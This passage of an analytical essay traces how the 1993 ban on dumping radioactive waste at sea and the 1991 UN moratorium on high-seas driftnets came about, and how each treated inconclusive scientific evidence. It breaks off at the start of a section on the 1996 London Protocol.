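The London Convention of 1972, which took effect in 1975, was the first worldwide treaty on dumping at sea. It sorted the more dangerous waste into two lists. States could not dump anything on the *black list*, such as mercury, crude oil or persistent plastics, except in trace amounts. Waste on the *grey list*, such as lead, arsenic and cyanides, needed special care and a special permit from the government concerned. Anything on neither list needed only a general permit. A state that wanted to ban the dumping of a substance therefore had to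 get it onto the black list, and until then the dumping was legal. The London Protocol of 1996 reversed this by listing what states may dump.

The negotiators put high-level radioactive waste, mainly spent reactor fuel and what is left after reprocessing it, on the black list, and low- and intermediate-level waste on the grey list. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was responsible for defining the boundary between the two categories and advising governments on dump sites and risk assessments.

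Rémi Parmentier, who campaigned against ocean dumping for Greenpeace from 1978, thought the boundary was in the wrong place. In *Greenpeace and the Dumping of Wastes at Sea* (1999), he objects that the IAEA's categories existed to protect workers who handled the waste and had little to do with how toxic or long-lived it was, so "low-level" waste could contain plutonium. The dumped waste did contain plutonium. Alpha emitters, which include plutonium, make up 0.7 of the 42.4 petabecquerels in OSPAR's inventory for the north-east Atlantic.

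### Who dumped what

A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second. The unit is tiny, so inventories use terabecquerels (TBq, a trillion becquerels) and petabecquerels (PBq, a thousand TBq). *Sea disposal of radioactive wastes*, by IAEA staff members Sjoblom and Linsley (1994), gives the following totals for 1946 to 1993, in TBq.

| Country | Atlantic | Pacific | Arctic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | – | 707 | 90,152 |
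| Britain | 35,078 | – | – |
| Switzerland | 4,419 | – | – |
| United States | 2,942 | 554 | – |
| Belgium | 2,120 | – | – |
| France | 353 | – | – |
| Netherlands | 336 | – | – |
| Others | 4 | 17 | – |
| Total | 45,252 | 1,278 | 90,152 |

France sank more than 46,000 drums of waste in the Atlantic, about a third as many as Britain, but they held only about 1% as much radioactivity. The table covers only what governments reported. According to The Conversation's *Dans les mers, des tonnes de déchets radioactifs laissés à l'abandon*, France's waste agency has since disclosed that France sank 3,200 tonnes of waste from its nuclear tests off Polynesia, the last of it in 1982.

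The Soviet Union dumped the most radioactive waste at sea and kept it secret for decades. It joined the convention in 1976 but went on sinking waste of every category in the Arctic and the Pacific, outside the zones the IAEA had approved and in shallower water than it recommended. Most of the radioactivity was in six submarine reactors and part of an icebreaker's reactor, sunk in the Kara Sea with damaged fuel inside. In 1981, the Soviet Union sank a submarine with two fuelled reactors. The parties to the convention had been debating only a third of the dumping until Greenpeace publicised the Soviet share in 1991 and 1992.

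### The 1983 vote and the seamen's boycott

Atlantic dumping was increasing when other countries began to object. It peaked in the early 1980s at 5 to 7 PBq a year. In the summer of 1982, four ships sank 10,000 tonnes of waste in what Parmentier calls the largest official operation ever at the European site. Japan wanted to dump waste at a site north of the Northern Mariana Islands, and the United States was considering scuttling as many as 100 old nuclear submarines. Several governments were also spending millions of dollars a year on ways to bury high-level waste *under* the seabed, which they argued was not dumping.

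At the convention's meeting in February 1983, the Pacific island states of Kiribati and Nauru proposed a ban on all radioactive dumping. The parties instead voted on a Spanish resolution that called on states to suspend dumping while a panel of experts reviewed its safety. The main European dumping site was in the Atlantic off north-western Spain. Nineteen states voted in favour. Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa, Switzerland and the United States voted against, and five others abstained, including France and the Soviet Union.

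The resolution was not binding, and Britain intended to continue dumping. When a member of parliament asked about the moratorium in April, the minister Alick Buchanan-Smith answered that "no such moratorium is in force", according to Hansard (1983), the record of parliamentary debates. He was legally correct, because the vote had not changed the convention or its lists, and the grey list still allowed dumping with a permit.

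That summer, Britain's National Union of Seamen called on its members to boycott the dumping ships, and an international federation of transport unions made a similar call elsewhere in Europe. Parmentier says that Greenpeace persuaded the unions to act. Their action led the British government to call off that year's operation. The government and the trade unions then commissioned a review led by the marine zoologist Fred Holliday. In 1984 he recommended that dumping stay suspended until further studies had compared it with disposal on land. No European government has reported dumping radioactive waste in the north-east Atlantic since 1982.

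The moratorium took hold in Britain because a small group of workers withheld cooperation that the government needed. Parmentier calls 1983 the first year of the nuclear age with officially no radioactive dumping, although the Soviet Union was still dumping in the Arctic and the Pacific.

### What the 1985 panel found

Experts assess this kind of dumping by calculating radiation doses, because any effect on health would be far too small to detect among illnesses with other causes. They assume a corrosion rate for the drums, model how currents carry the radionuclides away, estimate the amount that fish and shellfish absorb, and work out how much radiation the people who eat the most seafood would receive in a year. They then compare that dose with the recommended limit for the public.

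In 1985, the convention's panel of experts found "no scientific or technical grounds" for treating dumping at sea differently from other ways of disposing of the same waste, provided states applied the accepted principles of radiation protection. This means that regulators should assess a plan to use the seabed by the same test as a plan to use a trench on land, not that dumping is safe.

The parties discussed the report at their meeting that year and generally agreed that it had shown neither that dumping low-level waste was environmentally dangerous nor that it was harmless.

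Writers on the two sides disagree about whether the panel was independent. Sjoblom and Linsley say the parties had asked for independent scientists. Parmentier says the IAEA appointed and controlled the panel, and that the parties found almost all its members to have a direct interest in dumping. Both may have a point, since most people qualified to model radioactive waste on the seabed had probably worked for the bodies that supervised its disposal.

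The parties then voted 26 to five, with seven abstentions, to extend the suspension. In their resolution, they requested further studies, including on whether anyone could prove that dumping would not harm human life or significantly damage the marine environment. In 1986 they set up an intergovernmental panel, known as IGPRAD, to consider the political, legal, economic and social aspects as well as the scientific ones.

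It is hard to see how any study could have supplied that proof. Radiation protection is based on the assumption that risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is free of risk. An expert who accepts this can call a dose trivial but not harmless. Under the same assumption, a trivial dose to billions of people over thousands of years adds up to some number of predicted deaths. The 1985 resolution therefore put the burden of proof on the states that wanted to dump, and set a standard that their own experts' methods could not meet. The critics of strict precaution in Section 1 had this kind of rule in mind.

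### IGPRAD ends without agreement

IGPRAD worked for about seven years in two groups, one on scientific and technical issues and the other on all other issues. The IAEA gave it papers on the risks of low radiation doses and on comparing sea and land disposal. According to Sjoblom and Linsley, entrenched positions hampered the scientific group throughout, and its conclusion was so ambiguous that governments on opposite sides cited it in November 1993. The final report set out options and left the choice to the parties.

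Sjoblom and Linsley wrote that no evidence presented to the group in those years indicated a significant radiological impact, past or future, from solid low-level waste, as long as states followed the IAEA's recommendations. Most of the Soviet dumping did not follow them, so this conclusion does not cover it.

Parmentier quotes a different part of the panel's work. In its final statement, the panel said that radionuclides spread in sea water and could cross borders, and that waste on the seabed is comparatively difficult to monitor and retrieve. The panel thought any assessment of sea disposal had to take these things into account.

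These two accounts are compatible, because the IAEA staff wrote about the likely dose and the panel wrote about what anyone could do if that estimate turned out to be wrong. Operators can inspect a store on land and, at some cost, dig it up, but a drum under 4,700 metres of water is practically out of reach. The best argument for the ban seems to be that a government could accept every figure in the dose calculations and still prefer the option that it could correct later.

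The argument was also useful legally, because the convention required the parties to base changes to its lists on "scientific or technical considerations", and a ban that rested only on public feeling would have been open to challenge. Britain maintained that the science favoured keeping the option of dumping at sea. According to Parmentier, most parties thought the panel's statement gave them the technical basis the convention required.

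Meanwhile, in 1991, the parties had adopted a resolution on applying a precautionary approach under the convention. At Rio in 1992, states encouraged the parties to finish their studies on replacing the voluntary moratorium with a ban, which more or less assumed that a ban would follow.

### The ban of November 1993

In October 1993, a month before the decisive meeting, Greenpeace caught a Russian navy ship discharging about 900 cubic metres of liquid waste into the Sea of Japan. The amount of radioactivity was minor. The IAEA inventory lists 1.4 TBq for everything the Russian Federation put into the Pacific in 1992 and 1993, less than a ten-thousandth of what Britain had sunk in the Atlantic. But the incident was a political disaster for the dumping states, and Sjoblom and Linsley report that it inflamed the debate.

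On 12 November, the parties voted 37 to 0 for a permanent ban, with Belgium, Britain, China, France and Russia abstaining, according to the Los Angeles Times' *37 Nations Vote to Ban Dumping of Nuclear Waste in Oceans*. Japan and the United States had opposed the moratorium in 1983 but now voted for the ban. Russia had just poured radioactive waste into the sea near Japan, and the US Navy had decided in 1984 to bury its old submarine reactors on land.

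Two of the abstaining states had tried to get exceptions. Russia offered to comply from 1995. Its environment minister said the country might need "one or two dumpings" before it had storage on land, and that it could stop by the end of 1994 with enough international help. The meeting rejected the delay but called on other states to help Russia.

Britain wanted the right to leave the ban after 15 years. *Sea dumping of radioactive waste banned* (Wilkie, 1993) explained that Britain had in mind the large steam generators from its first nuclear power stations, most of which stood on the coast. Towing the generators out to sea on barges would be far cheaper than cutting them up and burying them. British officials also argued that, for some kinds of waste, the alternatives might do more damage than disposal in the deep ocean. This objection was serious, because a comparison of risks has to include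 the risk to the workers who cut up radioactive generators.

The London Convention's *Amendments to the Annexes to the Convention* (1993) replaced the black-list entry for high-level waste with "radioactive wastes or other radioactive matter". The convention had an exception for substances that the sea quickly renders harmless, and the amendments stopped states from using it for radioactive waste. Because everything contains some natural radioactivity, a literal ban would have covered harbour mud, so the parties exempted materials with trivial levels, which the IAEA was to define. They also suspended disposal under the seabed until they decided otherwise.

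The ban applies to dumping from ships, aircraft, platforms and other structures at sea, but not to discharges through pipes from the shore. Nuclear plants such as Sellafield in England and La Hague in France could still discharge radioactive liquids into coastal waters with a permit. When Japan began releasing treated water from the Fukushima plant through an undersea tunnel in 2023, it classed the release as a discharge from land, although Greenpeace and others disputed this.

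### Opting out, and deciding not to

Each party had 100 days to declare that it did not accept the ban, and only Russia did. Under the resolution, the older moratorium would continue for any state that opted out, but compliance with it was still voluntary.

According to Hansard, Britain's agriculture minister, Gillian Shephard, told parliament that Britain accepted the ban because "the weight of international opinion" made dumping impractical. She said the evidence showed that controlled dumping did not harm the marine environment or threaten human health, and that it was the best practicable option for some waste. Britain would contribute to the convention's later scientific review and was ready to reopen the question if opinion changed.

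Opting out would also have gained Britain very little, because it had already agreed under the 1992 OSPAR Convention not to dump in the north-east Atlantic before 2008. Wilkie added that Britain would have found it awkward to reject an inconvenient ban while telling Japan to respect the one on whaling.

The OSPAR Convention prohibited dumping low- and intermediate-level waste but let Britain and France keep the option of resuming after 15 years. In July 1998, three years after Greenpeace's campaign over the Brent Spar oil installation, the parties removed that option, which neither country had used. The change, OSPAR Decision 98/2, took effect in 1999.

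Russia accepted the global ban in 2005, and NEI Magazine reported that all 81 parties had then formally promised to stop dumping. The Russian government had said in 1993 that it had nowhere else to put the waste, which was evidently true. Japan paid for a floating plant near Vladivostok that has treated liquid waste from nuclear submarines since 2001. Like the developing countries supported by the ozone fund, Russia objected to the cost of a restriction and joined after others had paid part of it.

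### Greenpeace's account and the IAEA authors' account

Parmentier claims that states would not have adopted the ban without Greenpeace. He describes 15 years of work that began in 1978, when Greenpeace first found a British dumping ship at sea and a falling drum smashed one of the group's dinghies. Pictures of later confrontations made the dumping visible. Greenpeace took part in the convention's meetings from 1983, sent delegates an annotated agenda before each important one, and eventually won full participation in IGPRAD over French and British objections.

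Sjoblom and Linsley attribute the ban to pressure from smaller countries that did no dumping, two decades of international law that restricted dumping sea by sea, the Rio conference and the news from the Sea of Japan. They do not give Greenpeace any role. States banned radioactive dumping in the Baltic in 1974 and the Mediterranean in 1976, before Greenpeace's campaign started.

Both accounts come from interested parties. Parmentier was describing his own success, while governments had just set aside the IAEA's advice and reduced its role under the convention to defining which materials are exempt. The evidence for Greenpeace's influence is strongest for the 1983 boycott and the exposure of Soviet and Russian dumping, and weaker for the votes. Most states that voted for the ban had never dumped radioactive waste and gave up nothing, so they may not have needed much persuading.

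The political scientist Lasse Ringius largely sides with Greenpeace in *Radioactive Waste Disposal at Sea* (2001). He attributes the ban to campaigners who spread the simple idea that the ocean is not a dustbin, and concludes that they prevailed over the radiation protection specialists who advised governments through the IAEA and a sister agency at the OECD. These specialists shared beliefs and methods, much like the epistemic communities that Haas described.

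Cost probably mattered as well. The countries that dumped the most had other places for the waste, though some were more expensive, and no power station had to close because of the ban. Britain could send low-level waste to a site at Drigg in Cumbria and keep the rest in stores, where much of its intermediate-level waste remains.

### The compulsory 25-year study

The 1993 amendment required the parties to complete a scientific study of all radioactive waste except high-level waste within 25 years, and every 25 years after that. After each study, they had to review whether such waste belonged on the black list. The first deadline was February 2019.

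This review clause is weaker than the Montreal Protocol's, which requires expert panels at least every four years. A state that wants to lift the ban also needs a two-thirds majority to amend the list, so an inconclusive study leaves the ban in place.

The parties met the requirement formally, by reviewing studies that others had already completed. In 2015, four years before the study was due, *Revised guidance on de minimis concept for radioactive waste adopted*, from IMO, the United Nations shipping agency that hosts the convention, reported that no party had told the agency of any deliberate radioactive dumping since the ban. Britain had promised in 1994 to take an active part in the scientific re-evaluation, but the IMO document also reported that no party had expressed interest in allowing dumping again. The ban remains in force.

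Much of the older evidence came from a surveillance programme, run through the OECD, that reported in 1995. It found no evidence of environmental harm at the north-east Atlantic site and calculated that the public received 0.002% of the recommended dose limit. If that limit was the usual one millisievert a year, the dose was roughly what natural background radiation delivers in four or five minutes.

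That figure comes from a model of doses to people, so it is of little use for judging effects on seabed animals, which for a long time were not the main concern. Chardon recalls that planners thought the abyssal plains were lifeless. The guidelines the parties adopted in 2015 for exempting materials from the ban included doses to marine plants and animals, so the meaning of "harmless" had widened since the 1985 panel.

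Measurements at the site were sparse. In 1988 a French expedition took sediment cores at unknown distances from the drums, because it could not locate them precisely. Ben Abdellah Aghzout, Busato and colleagues recently analysed those cores and detected no artificial radionuclides (*Étude de la radioactivité du plancher océanique dans la zone de dépôt*). They also say that the agreements provided for regular monitoring that never took place. The 1993 text does not quite support this, since it requires a study but does not say that anyone must visit the site. OSPAR records a few expeditions since 1995, which detected releases of some radionuclides at levels it describes as not radiologically significant.

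### The drums in 2025 and 2026

NODSSUM, a project led by the French national research centre, CNRS, returned to the dumping area to find individual drums. From June to July 2025, the underwater robot Ulyx scanned the seabed with sonar. *Unprecedented mapping of radioactive barrels in the North-East Atlantic* (2025), from IN2P3, the CNRS institute for nuclear and particle physics, reports that the survey mapped 3,355 drums across 163 square kilometres, about 1% of the dumping area. The drums lay in lines along the ships' routes.

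On a second expedition, from 27 May to 28 June 2026, scientists visited the drums in the submersible Nautile, which made 20 dives to more than 4,700 metres. *Que deviennent les fûts de déchets radioactifs immergés dans l'Atlantique ?*, by the mission's leaders, Escartin and Chardon (2026), reports that the team inspected several dozen drums, some badly corroded and spilling their contents onto the seabed. At five sites the team sampled sediment, water, animals and microbes right beside the drums.

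Instruments on board detected four radionuclides:

- *Cobalt-60* and *niobium-94*, which Escartin and Chardon link specifically to this waste. Both form when neutrons strike metal inside a reactor. Cobalt-60 loses half its activity every five years or so, and less than half a percent of what went down in 1982 is left.
- *Caesium-137* and *americium-241*, which are also present in fallout from weapons tests and nuclear accidents. Here the team found them in much larger amounts than fallout would explain.

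Radionuclides have therefore escaped from at least some drums. The researchers have interpreted this more cautiously than the press. CNRS's *Radioactive waste dumped in the Atlantic* (2026) says that activity near the drums was higher than expected for the area but still low, and that scientists could handle the samples without major precautions. Subatech's *NODSSUM* (2026), from one of the participating laboratories, says that the team had detected no significant environmental contamination at that stage. This is compatible with the "significant" signals that Escartin and Chardon report, because they meant that the instruments had clearly picked up radionuclides from the waste, whereas Subatech was describing how contaminated the surroundings were.

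The Week's headline, *200K barrels of radioactive waste are leaking in the Atlantic*, went well beyond what the scientists had found. They had closely examined a few dozen of the 200,000 drums and found their condition very uneven. The planners of the 1970s also expected leaks, and OSPAR's *2026 NODSSUM research cruise to historic dump site of low-level radioactive waste* (2026) repeats that slow release was part of the disposal concept. A leak would count against the original assessments if it came sooner, or carried more radioactivity into living things, than modelled.

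Researchers do not yet know whether radionuclides from the drums have harmed the animals living on them. Anemones, sponges and crabs live on the drums, which provide a hard surface on a muddy plain. Escartin and Chardon suggest that this could make it easier for radionuclides to pass into living organisms, with unknown consequences. To show harm, the team would have to find the radionuclides inside the animals and show that the doses were high enough to damage them. In July 2026, the team expected the laboratory work to take several more months.

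## The United Nations moratorium on high-seas driftnets

In December 1991 the United Nations General Assembly called for a worldwide moratorium on large driftnets by the end of 1992. The harm was easier to see than that of radioactive waste, because crews hauled up dead dolphins and seabirds along with their catch. But scientists could not determine whether those deaths were shrinking whole populations, and they had hardly any data for most species.

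### Forty thousand kilometres of net

A driftnet is a curtain of nylon mesh that hangs from floats at or just below the surface. According to the US Marine Mammal Commission's *1991 MMC Annual Report* (1991), crews joined panels about 50 metres long into nets up to 60 kilometres long and about 10 metres deep. They set the nets in the evening, let them drift overnight and hauled them in in the morning. In the peak season, about 850 vessels from Japan, Taiwan and South Korea set as much as 40,000 kilometres of net a night, roughly enough to go around the Earth.

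FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, attributes the growth of these fleets partly to coastal states shutting foreign vessels out of their exclusive economic zones (the waters up to 200 nautical miles from shore). Demand for fish was also rising, and cheap nylon twine made it profitable to pursue stocks scattered across the open ocean.

Most of the vessels fished for neon flying squid in the North Pacific, while others fished for salmon, albacore tuna or billfish. The nets also caught any other animal too large to slip through the mesh, including dolphins, turtles and seabirds, which drown if held under water. The United States and Canada worried about salmon that hatch in their rivers and feed for years on the high seas, and the island states of the South Pacific worried about albacore.

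Scientists had studied very little of this *bycatch*, or unintended catch. In a worldwide review from the early 1990s, FAO found that they had reliably estimated both the total catch and its effect on the population in only one case, the Dall's porpoises that died in the nets of one Japanese salmon fleet. Much of Taiwan's recent expansion was barely documented.

### A moratorium with a scientific way out

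South Pacific governments were the first to act. In November 1989 they adopted the Wellington Convention, which prohibits fishing in the region with driftnets longer than 2.5 kilometres. Because the driftnet fleets came from outside the region, they added a protocol that let outside states accept the same ban. The United States signed that protocol but not a second one, which covered the national waters of Pacific Rim countries. An older treaty still let Japan catch salmon with driftnets in American waters.

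A month after Wellington, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 44/225, *Large-scale pelagic driftnet fishing and its impact on the living marine resources* (1989). David Payton, a New Zealand diplomat, had combined two earlier drafts after informal talks, according to his draft of 11 December 1989, and the text reads like a compromise. The Assembly recommended moratoria on all large-scale driftnet fishing by 30 June 1992, but states could avoid a region's moratorium, or lift it later, by taking effective conservation measures there. These measures had to prevent "unacceptable impact" and rest on "statistically sound analysis" made jointly by the states with an interest in the region's fisheries.

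These conditions favoured the opponents of driftnets. Nobody could produce a statistically sound analysis from poor data, and a Japanese analysis would not count as joint if American scientists refused to sign it. As with the last cut in the Montreal Protocol, the restriction would go ahead if the science stayed inconclusive. But the Assembly did not define "unacceptable", so the dispute could easily continue even after everyone had agreed on the numbers.

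In the meantime the Assembly called for no further expansion of high-seas driftnetting, an end to it in the South Pacific by 1 July 1991, and a review of the evidence by 30 June 1991. The resolution was addressed to "all members of the international community", a phrase that could include Taiwan and South Korea, which were not then UN members. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding. The Assembly reaffirmed these measures in Resolution 45/197 in December 1990.

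### What the observers counted

Much of the evidence came from a monitoring programme that the US Congress started in 1987. Congress ordered the government to negotiate agreements with the driftnet nations to put observers on their vessels and count what the nets caught. If a nation refused, the government had to certify it under the Pelly Amendment, a law that allows the president to restrict imports of a certified nation's fish. Japan, Taiwan and South Korea signed agreements in 1989.

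Observers covered about 4% of the Japanese squid fleet that year. In 1990, 74 observers from Japan, Canada and the United States watched 2,879 net retrievals, about 12% of the fleet's operations. The table shows their counts, as reported by the Marine Mammal Commission, alongside the totals that Japanese scientists estimated for the whole squid fleet.

| 1990 season | Counted by observers | Estimated for the fleet |
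|---|---|---|
| Neon flying squid | 7.9 million | 106 million |
| Pacific pomfret | 3.2 million | 33.8 million |
| Skipjack tuna | 162,631 | – |
| Albacore tuna | 90,011 | – |
| Blue sharks | 81,956 | 700,000 |
| Seabirds | 30,464 | 270,000 |
| Salmon | 9,747 | 141,000 |
| Marine mammals | 2,281 | 24,000 |
| Sea turtles | 35 | 406 |

In all, the fleet caught more than 41 million animals of over 100 species other than squid, or about two for every five squid. Four-fifths of these animals were pomfret, a fish few people were campaigning to protect. The Commission thought the observers' counts were too low, because some animals died in the nets and fell out before reaching the deck.

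In the Taiwanese and Korean programmes, trained observers from both countries could not identify all the species they saw, and the US fisheries service judged the 1990 results statistically unreliable. The results also came out in September and October 1991, months after the scientific review that was supposed to use them.

The data eventually allowed a proper estimate of the salmon catch. *Incidental Catches of Salmonids in the 1991 North Pacific Squid Driftnet Fisheries* (Pella, Rumbaugh and Dahlberg, 1995) estimates that the Japanese squid fleet caught 43,700 salmon in 1991, with a 90% confidence interval of 9,500 to 90,000. The estimate was calculated by multiplying the average salmon catch on an observed trip by the number of trips, separately for small and large vessels. The interval is wide because the small vessels took nearly all the salmon and only 15 of them carried observers.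 One small vessel caught an estimated 2,236 salmon, while no observed large vessel caught more than 24.

Even the top of that range is small compared with the catch of Alaska's coastal fisheries, which were landing well over 100 million salmon a year. Pella and colleagues add that it was also small compared with estimates of illegal catches on the high seas. So squid boats that obeyed the rules turned out to account for little of the salmon loss that had first worried Americans. But many boats broke the rules, and in the summer of 1991 the satellite transmitters required by the agreements showed at least 21 Taiwanese and Korean vessels in closed northern waters where salmon were likely to be.

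### The review at Sidney

In June 1991, scientists and officials from the driftnet nations, the United States, Canada and Australia met in Sidney, British Columbia, to conduct the review the Assembly had requested. They had two seasons of data from Japanese squid vessels but, because of the delays, nothing usable from the other two fleets. According to the Marine Mammal Commission, which took part and wanted the fishery closed, the participants concluded that northern right whale dolphins and Pacific white-sided dolphins had declined and would probably keep declining because of driftnets.

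This conclusion covered two of more than a hundred species, and the evidence for it was weaker than it sounds. Mangel (1993), in *Effects of High-Seas Driftnet Fisheries on the Northern Right Whale Dolphin*, calculated that driftnets had reduced the species to between 24% and 73% of its 1978 abundance. The range was wide because estimates of the remaining population differed enormously. He thought that even the most pessimistic figure presented at Sidney might be too optimistic.

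Mangel also objected to quoting the catch as a fraction of an animal per unit of fishing effort. Most sets caught no dolphins, but a few caught a large part of a pod at once, which could wipe out a breeding group. Quoting an average makes it sound as though the nets thinned the population evenly. A small observer programme can also easily miss these rare, large catches.

Mangel's argument about statistical power bears most directly on the burden of proof. Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect that exists. With such poor population estimates, scientists could miss a serious decline. Mangel argued that a fishing nation that claimed its fishing had no effect, or that its management plan was successful, should therefore have to show that its analysis would have revealed a problem. This seems statistically sound, but it doesn't settle how large a decline the study should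 be able to detect, or who should pay for the study.

The participants at Sidney did not consider effects on the food web, although the Japanese squid fleet alone might well have affected it by removing about 145 million fish and squid a year. The Commission thought this omission was serious enough that it paid for its own study.

### Japan changes its position

Governments drew opposite conclusions from the Sidney review. The United States, which had argued in 1990 that the burden of proof lay with the fishing nations, told the UN that the data showed waste and possible damage to the whole ecosystem. It admitted that comparable data did not exist for other oceans. It argued that without such data states could never agree on acceptable conservation measures there, so the moratorium had to be global. Japan replied in September that nothing at Sidney had shown unacceptable impacts or ruled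 out effective management.

On 11 October 1991 the United States and Japan submitted rival drafts to the General Assembly. The United States proposed ending all large-scale driftnetting on the high seas by 30 June 1992, while Japan proposed further study. On 26 November Japan announced that it would stop such fishing by the end of 1992.

Japan had not been persuaded on the science, and trade pressure is a likelier explanation. In August the US government had certified Taiwan and South Korea because of the vessels in closed waters. President Bush postponed sanctions for 90 days, but the certifications showed that the government was prepared to start the process. Japan also had few allies left. Canada, New Zealand and the South Pacific states supported the American view, and European Community ministers agreed in November to phase out their own high-seas driftnets.

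In return, the Americans accepted a moratorium of indefinite length instead of an outright ban and agreed to postpone the deadline by six months. The Japanese squid season ran from June to December, so the delay gave Japan one more season, though with reduced fishing effort.

### "Failed to conclude"

The Assembly adopted Resolution 46/215 by consensus on 20 December 1991, with Japan and the United States among its 30 sponsors. Governments were to halve their driftnet fishing effort by 30 June 1992, using fewer vessels and shorter nets and fishing a smaller area. They were to have a full moratorium on the high seas in place by 31 December 1992.

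The preamble of the UN General Assembly resolution *Large-scale pelagic drift-net fishing and its impact on the living marine resources* (1991) records, in an odd double negative, that some members of the international community had reviewed the best available data and "failed to conclude that this practice has no adverse impact" that threatens the conservation and sustainable management of marine life.

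The sentence applies equally to a reviewer who found serious harm and one who found nothing either way, since neither would have concluded that driftnets were safe. It treats both results as grounds for a moratorium. Driftnets needed a positive finding of safety, so an inconclusive review counted against them. Since the sentence refers only to "some members", it would have been true even if Japan's own scientists had found driftnets safe. This probably made it easier for Japan to sponsor a text whose scientific premise it had disputed three months earlier.

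The next paragraph of the preamble goes further, stating that the evidence had confirmed the grounds for concern and had not demonstrated that the impact "can be fully prevented". The 1989 test had been whether states could prevent *unacceptable* impact. A driftnet nation could in principle have met that test, but not the new one, because no fishery can fully prevent its impact on other species. The parties to the London Convention had set a similarly unreachable standard for radioactive waste in 1985.

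In the operative part of the 1991 resolution, the Assembly did not repeat the exception based on joint analysis. It did recall the earlier resolutions, so a government could still argue that the exception survives. The resolution set no end date or review. On paper, the driftnet moratorium is easier to lift than the 1993 ban on radioactive dumping, which can be lifted only by formal amendment, but no procedure would prompt anyone to try.

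### Burke, Freeberg and Miles against the moratorium

*United-Nations Resolutions on Driftnet Fishing*, by the American scholars Burke, Freeberg and Miles (1994), was the most thorough attack on the resolutions. They argued that the best available evidence did not support the resolutions and that political pressure, mainly from the United States, had produced them. By their reading of the observer data, the North Pacific squid fisheries had some of the lowest bycatch rates of any known fishery, whatever the gear. They said the Assembly had ignored most of this evidence.

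They also objected on legal grounds. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, all states may fish on the high seas, and conservation measures there should rest on the best scientific evidence available. For species caught by accident, the aim is to keep populations above the level at which their reproduction may become seriously threatened. A large number of deaths does not by itself show that a population is at risk of falling below that level.

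The 1991 resolution mentions both the Sidney review and a later symposium in Tokyo, so the complaint that the Assembly ignored the data is a bit unfair. But the claim about bycatch rates is plausible. Shrimp trawlers, for example, often discard several times the weight of the shrimp they keep.

A low kill rate per kilometre of net can still be too high for a particular species. Dolphins breed slowly, and a fleet that sets tens of thousands of kilometres of net can kill many of them even at a low rate. Burke and colleagues compared driftnets with other gear, while Mangel compared deaths with the number of dolphins left, so both could be right. The evidence on dolphins seems strong enough to have justified firm restrictions on the squid fishery. Almost no evidence existed for the Atlantic and Indian Oceans, and the case for including them depended entirely on who bore the burden of proof.

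The remedy was also open to dispute. FAO thought that regional bodies could resolve most of the conflicts if they set acceptable levels of bycatch and monitored the fleets, although this would take much money and expertise. The illegal fishing of 1991 is a practical argument against that approach. Inspectors enforcing a closed area must prove which side of a line a vessel was on, but under a complete moratorium any vessel fishing with a large driftnet on the high seas is in breach.

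FAO also saw few important differences between driftnets on the high seas and near the coast, except that the high seas are harder to regulate. Many small boats with short nets could do as much damage as a few large boats. FAO reported that Sri Lanka's coastal fishery might be killing several tens of thousands of dolphins and other small cetaceans a year, possibly as many as the whole Japanese squid fleet killed. The Assembly had expressly excluded small-scale coastal fishing by developing countries from the resolutions. This exclusion made the resolutions easier to adopt but is hard to defend on biological grounds.

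The critics feared the driftnet moratorium would set a precedent for other fisheries. The Assembly has not followed that precedent consistently. In 2004 it refused a moratorium on high-seas bottom trawling, according to *United Nations Let High Seas Trawlers Plow Ahead* (2004), a post by the campaign group Oceana.

### Populations and nets since 1992

The reference publisher EBSCO reports that large driftnets almost disappeared from the North Pacific. The South Pacific driftnet fishery had ended before the 1991 deadline. In 1992 the U.S. Congress strengthened the sanctions behind the moratorium with a law that denies port access to vessels from offending nations and can lead to import bans.

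Researchers know much less about what happened to the animals. NOAA Fisheries' *High-Seas Driftnet Fisheries of Japan, Korea and Taiwan in the North Pacific* records that the fleets fished through 1992 without scientific observers, and that the partners cancelled a second season of observation on Japan's tuna driftnetters once the moratorium was agreed. Most of the data on the fishery's effects had come from the fishery itself, and these data ended when it closed. No later survey appears to have established whether northern right whale dolphins recovered in the central North Pacific. Regional scientists have since assessed South Pacific albacore as not overfished, but this doesn't show what would have happened if driftnetting had continued.

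Some driftnetting continued. The UN General Assembly's *Large-scale pelagic drift-net fishing; unauthorized fishing in zones of national jurisdiction* (1996) urged governments that had not yet enforced the moratorium to do so. In 2018 the American and Chinese coastguards caught the vessel Run Da in the North Pacific with driftnets and about 80 tonnes of salmon on board.

NOAA Fisheries' *Annual Driftnet Reports to Congress* still refer to the "continued widespread use" of large driftnets on the high seas. The phrase is poor evidence of present conditions because it comes from a finding that Congress wrote into law in 1990.

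The 2026 patrols are more informative. Operation North Pacific Guard began in the early 1990s to enforce the driftnet moratorium and now covers all illegal fishing, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG, Canadians, International Partners Conclude Operation North Pacific* (2026). Japan and South Korea, whose fleets it was set up to watch, now take part. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *L'opération North Pacific Guard renforce les relations avec le Japon* (2026) reports 52 potential violations from 30 inspections at sea, and 21 more from flights over 344 vessels. The violations it describes include shark finning and the illegal killing of dolphins, but not driftnet use. This suggests driftnet fishing is now rare in the North Pacific, although a two-month patrol could miss a few vessels.

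The US government still reports to Congress under the High Seas Driftnet Fishing Moratorium Protection Act, but now uses the act against illegal fishing in general. Oceana's *NOAA's Report Outlines Progress in Fight Against IUU Fishing* says that the 2026 report gave Grenada, Mexico and China negative certifications because they had not corrected earlier violations. Their vessels could lose access to American ports.

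Driftnets remain common in the northern Indian Ocean. In 2020 Charles Anderson and colleagues estimated that tuna gillnets there, most of them driftnets, were killing about 80,000 small cetaceans a year. That is more than three times the number of marine mammals the Japanese squid fleet caught in 1990. The region's tuna commission extended its ban on large driftnets from the high seas to national waters in 2022, but Pakistan, one of the main gillnet nations, had objected and is not bound by it.

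## The 1996 London Protocol and its list of permitted wastes

The 1991 driftnet resolution treated an inconclusive review as a reason to restrict one kind of fishing. In 1996, the parties to the London Convention applied similar reasoning to nearly everything a ship can dump at sea, including wastes that nobody had yet studied or even produced.

The 1972 convention originally let governments permit the dumping of anything not on its black list. Article 4 of the London Protocol, adopted on 7 November 1996, prohibits dumping "any wastes or other matter" except materials listed in Annex 1, which still require a permit. Annex 1 is a *reverse list*, which names what is permitted and leaves everything else prohibited.

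Changing the lists of wastes in either treaty takes two-thirds of the votes. If the parties are evenly split over whether a new chemical residue is dangerous, neither side can change the lists, so the residue may be dumped at sea under the original convention but not under the Protocol.

### The phase-outs before the Protocol

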